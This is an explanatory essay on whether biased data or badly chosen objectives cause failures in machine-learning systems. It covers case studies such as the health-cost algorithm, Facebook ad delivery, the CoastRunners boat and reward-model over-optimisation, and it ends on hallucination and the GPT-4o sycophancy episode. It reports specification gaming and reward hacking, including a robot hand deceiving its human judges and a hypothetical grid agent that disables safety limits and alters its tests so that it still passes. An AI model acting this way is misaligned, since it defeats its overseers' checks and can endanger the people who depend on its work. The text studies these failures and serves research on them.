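Researchers speak of bias amplification when a model's output is more skewed than its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found it in software that labels photographs, using the imSitu dataset, where each label names an activity and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training images, but only 16% in the model's predictions for new images.

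A model can produce a fall of that size by guessing the more common gender whenever a picture is unclear. Suppose 100 new pictures show people cooking, 33 of them men, and the person's gender is unclear in half of the pictures. If the model always guesses "woman" for those, it labels only 16 or 17 people as men. Those guesses are right two times in three, so no other policy would score better on the unclear pictures. For "serving", the share of men fell from 40% to 12%, which would require the model to guess "woman" for about 70% of the pictures. This account is a simplification, but Zhao and colleagues note that a classifier built purely for accuracy can learn to predict the majority label every time.

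Only 45.75% of the verbs in imSitu showed amplification, though the effect was stronger among verbs whose training images leaned heavily towards one gender. In a second dataset, MS-COCO, 65.67% of the objects that appeared with men or women showed it. So the biased-data prediction that a model only reproduces the skew in its data was wrong for many labels but roughly right for many others.

The researchers then changed only the last step, in which the model turns its scores into labels. They kept the training images and learned parameters the same, but required the share of men for each verb across the whole test set to stay within five percentage points of their share in training. The method met this constraint only partly. The share of men among people labelled as cooking rose from 16% to 20%, and average amplification on the test images fell from 4.2 points to 2.5. Accuracy fell only from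 24.1% to 24.0%.

That is good evidence that some of the additional skew came from how the model chose its labels. The data could still be a cause of the remaining skew, because even a perfect version of this repair would only have returned men to 33% of the cooks, as in the training images. Using those images as the standard assumes that 33% is acceptable, which is a separate question.

### The health-cost algorithm

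Amplification begins with a skew in the training examples, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) described a case in which the records were accurate and the model predicted them well for both races. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, and one such algorithm's scores for them.

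The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings showed the same pattern. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but they had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Care for a Black patient cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for an equally sick white patient. The reasons probably include Black patients' worse access to care, their distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

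The study's most quoted figures are that Black patients made up 17.7% of those put forward and should have made up 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally sick. No retrained model achieved that share, and the simulation had the advantage of using patients' actual health, which a model must predict.

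A second experiment is more useful for finding the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models using the same patients, inputs and procedure, and changed only what each model had to predict. Among patients in the top 3% of scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer changed only the prediction target, to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

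A defender of the biased-data explanation could reply that the cost records are biased data. They describe a health system that spends less on Black patients, and the model learned that inequality from them. The researchers themselves write that developers must change the data they feed the algorithm, "specifically, the labels".

The single-change test helps here because the defender must name a change to the data that would have worked. Adding more Black patients would not have worked, since their costs would still have understated their needs. Checking the bills for errors would not have helped either, since the bills were right. Predicting something other than cost did work. One can call that new data, as with the new labels proposed for Amazon's hiring model, but the name affects what engineers do next. Engineers who hear that the data are biased will look for missing patients and false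 entries and find neither, while those who hear that they predicted the wrong thing will turn to the diagnoses, which the hospital already had. For this reason, I think the objective is the better explanation. Biased data may still explain some of the unfairness that remains after switching to diagnoses, because people who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness.

The structural explanation also passes the test. If equally sick patients had received equal care, costs would have tracked needs much better, and the original algorithm would have done far less harm. Doctors also had a chance to correct the scores, since they made many of the enrolment decisions, but they corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had followed the scores without regard to race.

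### Skewed ad delivery

A system can also treat groups differently even when everyone involved has asked it to include them all. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, and Facebook then holds an auction each time it has space to show someone an ad. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also considers how people generally respond to the ad and how relevant it expects that user to find it. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on their own ads to see who would receive them.

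In one experiment, researchers ran identical ads for identical audiences and varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw the ad at the smallest budgets, but fewer than 45% at the largest. The likely reason is that other advertisers bid more to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses those auctions.

The content of the ad had a much larger effect. An ad for bodybuilding went to an audience that was more than 75% male, and one for cosmetics to an audience that was more than 90% female, although the researchers had not targeted either by gender. They suspected that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures. To check, they made pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square while the original image remained in the file. Among all American users, the invisible "masculine" pictures still reached a clearly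 more male audience than the invisible "feminine" ones, a difference that users' reactions to the pictures could not explain.

The researchers then advertised real jobs, with the same target audience, budget and timing for each. In the most extreme case, the people who saw ads for lumber industry jobs were 90% male and 72% white. Those who saw ads for supermarket cashier jobs were 85% female, and those who saw ads for taxi company jobs were 75% Black.

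Facebook predicts relevance from users' past behaviour, so biased records may well have contributed to the differences in who saw each job ad, but no outsider could retrain the system to find out how much. Suppose, though, that the records are perfect and that men really do click on lumber ads more often. A system designed to maximise clicks will still show those ads mostly to men, and some women who would have applied will not see them. The same sorting seems harmless for music. Ali and colleagues found that an ad for country albums went mainly to white users and one for hip-hop albums mainly to Black users. The harm depends on what is being advertised, so correcting the records alone would not remove it.

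The budget experiment is the clearest exception to the biased-data explanation in this group of studies, because a change in spending changed who saw the ad while the ad and its target audience stayed the same. Its effect was also the smallest, at about ten percentage points.

### When fairness criteria conflict

Even with perfect data, a result could be fair in one sense and unfair in another, because some definitions of fairness are incompatible. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) proved this for predictions about people.

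Suppose an algorithm flags patients for extra care in two groups of 100, where 50 patients in the first group and 20 in the second need it. In each group, it finds 80% of those in need and is right about 80% of the people it flags. In the first group, it finds 40 of the 50 and flags 50 people, so it raises 10 false alarms among the 50 who don't need care, a rate of 20%. In the second, it finds 16 of the 20 and flags 20 people, so it raises 4 false alarms among 80, a rate of 5%. The algorithm performs equally well for both groups on the first two measures, but its false alarm rate is four times higher in the first group.

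No mistake in the records caused the difference. If $p$ is the share of a group in need, $v$ the share of flagged patients who really need care, and $m$ the share of needy patients whom the algorithm misses, then simple counting gives

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot (1-m).$$

When $p$ differs between two groups, $v$, $m$ and the false-alarm rate cannot all be equal, unless the algorithm makes no false alarms or misses everyone who needs care. Better data may reduce the errors and so make the conflict smaller, but as long as false alarms remain, someone has to choose which measures to equalise.

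Jalal and colleagues proved a similar result for programs like PULSE. If one group is in the majority and the program sometimes confuses it with the others, no method can both keep each group's share of the output equal to its share of the input and be equally accurate for every group. Suppose the input has 80 dogs and 20 cats, and the program turns 10 cats into dogs. To keep the totals the same, it must also turn 10 dogs into cats, so it gets 50% of the cats wrong but only 12.5% of the dogs. If the error rates were equal, it would turn more dogs into cats than cats into dogs, and the output would have too many cats.

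When the images show people, the choice of groups adds to the problem. Turning a South Asian face into an East Asian one is an error if the two are treated as separate groups, but not if both count as Asian. Jalal and colleagues proved that when blurred images don't fully distinguish the two, a program cannot be equally accurate across white and Asian people and also across white, South Asian and East Asian people. They favoured posterior sampling partly because it keeps groups in the right proportions without requiring anyone to define them. But they acknowledged that it leaves a minority with a higher error rate than the majority, which conflicts with the view that historically oppressed groups are owed particular attention.

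## How did the objective come to take the blame?

The developers of the health-cost algorithm had accurate records but trained it to predict the wrong quantity. Norbert Wiener warned about that kind of mistake in a lecture in December 1959, almost six decades before the Gender Shades audit. A largely separate group of researchers later developed a theory of the problem.

### Wiener's warning and Goodhart's law

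Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written *Cybernetics*, about control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the printed version of the lecture, he rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in. IBM's checkers programs adjusted their strategy by studying past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of practice they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener worried that a machine could ruin its owner even with good instructions and good data, which people who said "garbage in, garbage out" assumed would give good results.

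One of Wiener's examples was a learning machine in charge of a nuclear war. It would have to practise on war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from the country's real aims, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles no one would buy. Wiener compared such machines to the talisman in "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

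Wiener's warning also depended on speed. If a machine finishes before people can step in, they need to know beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". A factory owner who checked the warehouse every week would lose little from a wrong purpose, because the owner could stop the machine early.

Researchers later called the problem Goodhart's law, a name taken from economics. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the best-known version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who reworded it in 1997 as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In economic policy,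 the regularity can collapse because people change their behaviour in response. A learning machine can cause the collapse without anyone else reacting, because it searches for whatever raises the measure.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) presented badly chosen objectives as a problem that machine-learning researchers could study in existing systems. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents had been about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, which they thought encouraged speculation. They used the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes, and if they reward it for each mess it cleans up, it can make more. The robot can also illustrate Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once it is used as a target. If the designers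 notice that a robot usually cleans more when it uses more bleach, and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designers may have chosen an objective that leads to harm when the system maximises it, "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". They may have a good way to judge the results, but one that takes too many resources to use often. Or they may have the right objective, but the system makes bad decisions because its training data are insufficient or poorly chosen, or because the model is too simple.

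The phrase about infinite data separates explanations that blame the objective from those that blame the data. If the objective is wrong, better data only make the system better at pursuing it. Amodei and colleagues put accidents caused by bad data in a separate category.

The paper also shows how separate the communities were. Its authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They named the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the long-term risks of very advanced AI, among the groups that had already thought broadly about AI safety. Fairness appeared as a one-line question about discrimination in a list of related problems that other researchers were working on. They expected the fields to have much to offer each other.

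### The CoastRunners boat

Six months later, Amodei and a colleague at OpenAI published what became the standard example. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they included the game in a set of tests for learning algorithms and trained the agent to maximise its score.

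The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

A boat can earn more points by circling than by finishing the race. To use invented numbers, suppose the course has 60 targets worth 10 points each, and a boat that follows it can hit each target once. Finishing the race then earns at most 600 points. If the three targets in the lagoon reappear every ten seconds, a circling boat earns 30 points every ten seconds and passes 600 points after 200 seconds.

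It is hard to blame a dataset for this, because the researchers never collected one. In supervised learning the examples exist before training begins, and people can inspect them. A reinforcement-learning agent instead looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$. The $\pi$ under the expectation means that the agent's own behaviour determines which situations it meets. Once the boat began to circle, nearly all its new experience came from the lagoon. Nothing in that experience was false, since the targets really were worth the points that the game awarded. More hours of play would have given the agent better evidence that circling paid.

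One remedy OpenAI suggested was to have the agent learn from recordings of human players, most of whom try to finish the race. The recordings would supply data, but they would help because they would also replace the objective, with the agent copying people instead of pursuing points. OpenAI also suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough. But it didn't report retraining the agent, so nobody applied the single-change test here.

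Rewarding the boat only for finishing might not fix the problem, because an agent that starts by steering at random may never finish and so never earn anything. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise is often hard to learn from, so experts replace it with more frequent rewards, which they usually design by trial and error. The targets gave the agent such frequent rewards.

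### The lists of specification gaming

By 2018 several people were keeping lists of such cases. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, combined them into a master list and announced it in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. The list was for clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. By 2020 it had about 60 entries (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020).

In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it.

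A list like this shows that specification gaming happens in many kinds of system, but not how often, because people submit the striking cases and nobody counts the objectives that worked. A 2022 experiment is more informative about frequency. Researchers wrote faulty rewards on purpose, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2025), in *Reward hacking*, released simulations from this work, including traffic control, a response to COVID and blood-glucose monitoring.

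### Why selection widens the gap

A designer does not have to overlook a lagoon for a score to mislead. Random error is enough. Suppose each candidate, which could be a job applicant or a possible answer from a chatbot, has a true value $X$, and the measured score is $X + Z$, where $Z$ is an error unrelated to $X$. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true value of a candidate with score $s$ is

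$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; s .$$

When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, luck.

Stronger selection makes the shortfall larger. If $X$ and $Z$ both have variance 1 and someone always picks the candidate with the highest score, the averages are as follows:

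| Number of candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

With errors like these, more selection makes the score overstate the winner's true value by more, but the true value keeps rising too. People get less than the score led them to expect, but they are no worse off than with less selection.

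That changes when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose most candidates have no error, but one in a thousand has an error that adds anything from hundreds to millions of points. Among 10 candidates, there are usually no such errors, so the winner is the best of the ten and has an average true value of about 1.5. Among 100,000 candidates, there are about 100 such errors, and the candidate with the largest one wins whatever its true value. The winner is then on average no better than a candidate picked at random, so the larger search loses the gain from the smaller one.

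El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved results of this kind. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when further selection stops helping and "strong" when it does harm. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak version. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, the strong version can apply, meaning that among the top-scoring candidates a higher score goes with a lower true value. They also give a rough limit on safe selection when errors are heavy-tailed. If score and true value have a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top 49% can be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

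### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured the effect in language models. Developers often train these models with the help of a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and over-optimisation occurs when answers get worse as their reward-model scores rise. Measuring this with human judges would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

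They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both methods they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from its starting point, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold scores fitted two curves:

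$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, for example, picking from about 150 answers would give the best results, and picking from 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted those up to 60,000.

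Independent normal error can't explain the fall, because under the formula for $\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s]$ the expected true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful.

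A faulty objective can be the product of inadequate data, because a reward model is itself a trained model. Proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Unlike the data frame, the objective frame explains why a small error in the proxy became a large one in the answers. Optimisation moved the answers towards the places where the proxy was wrong.

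Because the gold model was only a stand-in for people, the experiment could not measure the other gap, between the answer people choose in a comparison and the answer that would serve them best.

Later work found the same problem in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, even though these methods have no separate reward model to act as an explicit proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4 used to judge quality.

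Developers often try to limit over-optimisation by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this works when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, in which case weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an enormous reward while staying close to its starting point and becoming no more useful, by very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model vastly overrates. The errors of the two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues thought these errors were probably not independent of the true value.

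In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias calculated how much additional data would help in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They proved that, in a simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. A curve of this shape very closely fitted the results of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. More data therefore improve the objective, but slowly. The theory also implies that developers should increase optimisation only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

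### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed how demanding it is to require that a proxy be simple enough to measure and never mislead. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

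Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the bedroom as well, it is no longer hackable, provided the robot follows a fixed plan. This proxy still ignores the kitchen, but it never gives one clean room a higher score than two.

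The second proxy fails once the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic is worth 1 to the owner and scores 1 on the proxy. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time is worth 1.5 on average but scores only 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the robot may choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so scores every policy the same. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. Two such sums with different weights will rank some pair of policies differently, and random policies supply the intermediate cases where the difference can appear. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the robot can choose from only a finite set of policies.

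The theorem proves only that a harmful improvement exists, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that their definition is strict, and left open whether a hackable proxy can be safe with high probability or under limited optimisation. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that it can be safe when optimisation is limited, since every useful reward model they tested was imperfect and optimising it still helped at first.

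### What the objective frame predicts

If the objective is at fault, the system should score well while doing the task badly, as the boat did, and this should happen during training, before its situation changes. Correcting the reward should help, but more experience with the same rewards should not.

The most distinctive prediction is that a faulty objective can do more harm as the optimiser improves. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a small mistake in the reward, while a weaker one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. Biased data don't usually have this effect. A better learning method trained on mislabelled photographs should reproduce the labels more faithfully, but it wouldn't search for the worst of them.

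The evidence mostly supports the prediction. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall as optimisation continued, and Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. A designer who had tested only a weaker version would have seen nothing wrong. But "a better optimiser" can also mean a larger model. When Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the start, and the gap between proxy and gold scores hardly changed. They tried only two sizes, so this is weak evidence that size is harmless, but it does show that capability can increase without a matching increase in optimisation pressure.

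Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, apply the prediction to an extreme case, an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed reward based on outcomes. Under their conditions, the agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An agent that acts at random is safe, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. They also prove that a suitably limited agent can do better than a random one, even with an imperfect reward.

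How far this applies to real systems depends on the theorem's assumption that learning one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. People's preferences are surely more regular than that, and a reward model that had learned the regularities would need less information. The theorem therefore makes the old warning precise but does not establish how much danger there is.

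### Are these only toy bugs?

Many of the listed cases come from games and simulators, and some depend on plain programming errors. One simulated robot, which was supposed to walk, hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. One could reasonably say that engineers only need to fix the simulator. Marklund and colleagues concede that most known examples are benign and that designers can usually patch the objective.

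Krakovna and colleagues reply that the bug matters less than the false assumption behind it. The robot's designers assumed that their simulator obeyed ordinary physics. The designers of a real traffic system might assume, perhaps without thinking about it, that its software has no security holes, and they could be wrong in the same way. The reply shows that such failures can happen outside simulators, but not that they are common. The health-cost algorithm is better evidence because it affected real patients and involved no bug. Language models that cheat on the tests used to train them have since added many cases.

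Patching also works only if someone notices the fault in time, which was Wiener's condition. OpenAI's researchers could see the boat going in circles, but Marklund and colleagues imagine a fault that would be harder to notice. In their example, an agent manages the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, it relaxes the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the code still passes its tests. The outage figures would improve until a blackout occurred.

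Amodei and colleagues answered the related objection that bad objectives merely reflect incompetent designers. They argued that the failures have general causes, such as goals that a system can only partly observe, which make it hard for anyone to choose a good objective. The experiments on reward models support them, since over-optimisation occurred even though nobody had written a careless rule.

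### Can "wrong objective" explain anything?

After any failure, someone can describe an objective that would have prevented it and say that the designers should have used it. If a face-analysis service fails on darker-skinned women, for example, a critic can say that its developers should have penalised those errors more heavily. Krakovna and colleagues broaden the explanation further by including the choice of training environment in the "task specification". On that definition, the agent that kept collecting shields also had a misspecified task, because its training episodes were too short, and almost no failures are left for the other explanations to cover.

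Blaming the objective is a useful explanation only if it can be wrong. One way to ensure this is to state the intended goal separately, then check whether the bad behaviour earned more training reward than the intended behaviour would have. By this test, the objective explains the boat's failure, since no boat could match its score by racing, but not the shield collector's, since shields earned nothing and collecting them left the agent with fewer apples. The experiment by Gao and colleagues meets the same standard, because they fixed the gold model before they optimised anything.

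Someone still has to say what the intended goal was, and people sometimes decide this only after seeing the result. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the flipped Lego block with Move 37, a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts came to admire. They place such solutions on a spectrum and admit they have no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones.

The structural explanation raises the harder problem of whose intention counts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write that large internet platforms mostly optimise recommendations for clicks, watch time and similar measures, and cite arguments that this promotes misinformation and anger. They add in a footnote that their paper's mention of YouTube stalled it while one of them worked at Google, and that some of the company's reviewers would have accepted the same paragraph about other platforms. Calling watch time a misspecified objective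 assumes that the company was trying to measure something else. If it wanted people to watch more videos, it specified its objective correctly, and a better proxy for viewers' interests would not help unless someone could make the company use it.

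## Are chatbot errors caused by the training data or by what training rewards?

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles. In post-training, developers adjust the model with example answers and rewards for answers that people or automatic graders score highly. When the chatbot later invents a date, flatters a user or cheats on a programming task, critics can blame the training text or the rewards, and they often blame both.

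### Invented facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

The usual explanation for chatbot errors is that models repeat mistakes from the web. Kalai and colleagues include this among the causes of error as "garbage in, garbage out", with conspiracy theories as an example. But a model that had copied a wrong birthday from a web page would probably give the same date each time, so three different dates for one birthday look more like guesses.

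Their main claim is that pretraining would lead to such guesses even if every sentence in the training text were true. Imagine ten correct birthday statements. Five give Albert Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the last two are each about a different person who appears nowhere else. If any one of the Einstein or Curie statements were removed, the other nine would still contain that person's birthday, but this isn't true of the last two. Since two of the ten statements are the only mention of a person, an eleventh statement from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone the collection has never mentioned. The mathematician Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed.

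A model may well memorise the two facts it saw once. Their number matters because it indicates how many facts it never saw.

A model could respond to an unfamiliar name with "I don't know", but pretraining discourages this. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose that text is the birthday of someone new to the model. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is $\log 365$, about 5.9. If it puts 90% on "I don't know" and spreads the other 10% evenly over the dates, its loss is $\log 3650$, about 8.2. Text that mentions a birthday usually states the date, so training pushes the model to state one too.

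Kalai and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let $s$ be the share of training statements about people who appear only once, and $N$ the number of statements. For birthdays, where each person has 364 possible wrong dates, the model's error rate is, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the gap between how much probability the model gives to the statements it treats as likely and how often those statements occur in the text. It should be small after pretraining, because a model with a large $\delta$ could reduce its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. If $s$ is 20%, a well-calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong with 100 million statements, and at least about 8% wrong with a million.

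Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a "fact" in that earlier framework is anything the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it makes a true statement that is absent from Wikipedia, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. Because copied errors don't count as hallucinations, the framework can't show whether they are rarer than invented ones. The 2025 paper assumes error-free text and predicts that real text will make matters worse.

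The data explanation is partly right, because the model could have learned everyone's birthday if the text had stated each one several times. But no collection covers every fact, and correcting the text would not help when it contains no mistakes. Missing data explain why the model can't give the right date, but the loss explains why it gives a date anyway. Hallucination is also avoidable, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could return "I don't know" for everything else. The theorem doesn't apply to such a program because it isn't designed to match the frequencies in the training text.

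Some errors fit neither explanation well. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and attribute V3's mistake to a poor model. Counting letters is difficult partly because language models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of single letters.

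### Why guessing pays

Post-training could train a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, and Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which post-training reduced hallucinations. They argue that developers' grading methods keep it from reducing them further. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability $p > 0$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none. On 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that picks dates at random will get about 3,640 wrong but still score about ten points more than a model that always answers "I don't know".

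Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The average score for guessing is then

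$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, each mistake costs nine points, and the model that guessed birthdays would finish 32,750 points behind the honest one. India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT also deducted points for wrong answers.

The arithmetic proves that guessing maximises a model's expected score. It is less certain how much real hallucination this explains, because a benchmark is not necessarily the reward used in training. A developer might train a model on something else and use benchmarks only to choose which version to release, which would still favour guessing, though less directly. Kalai and colleagues support this part of their case with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but did not retrain a model under different scoring.

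A developer whose model admits ignorance will fall in the rankings unless the people who run them change the scoring. Kalai and colleagues therefore call their remedy "socio-technical". They think adding a few specialised hallucination tests would achieve little while the main tests still reward bluffing.

### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

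OpenAI mostly attributed the update's sycophancy to rewards. During reinforcement learning, the company scores each answer using several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and popular with users, and the weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

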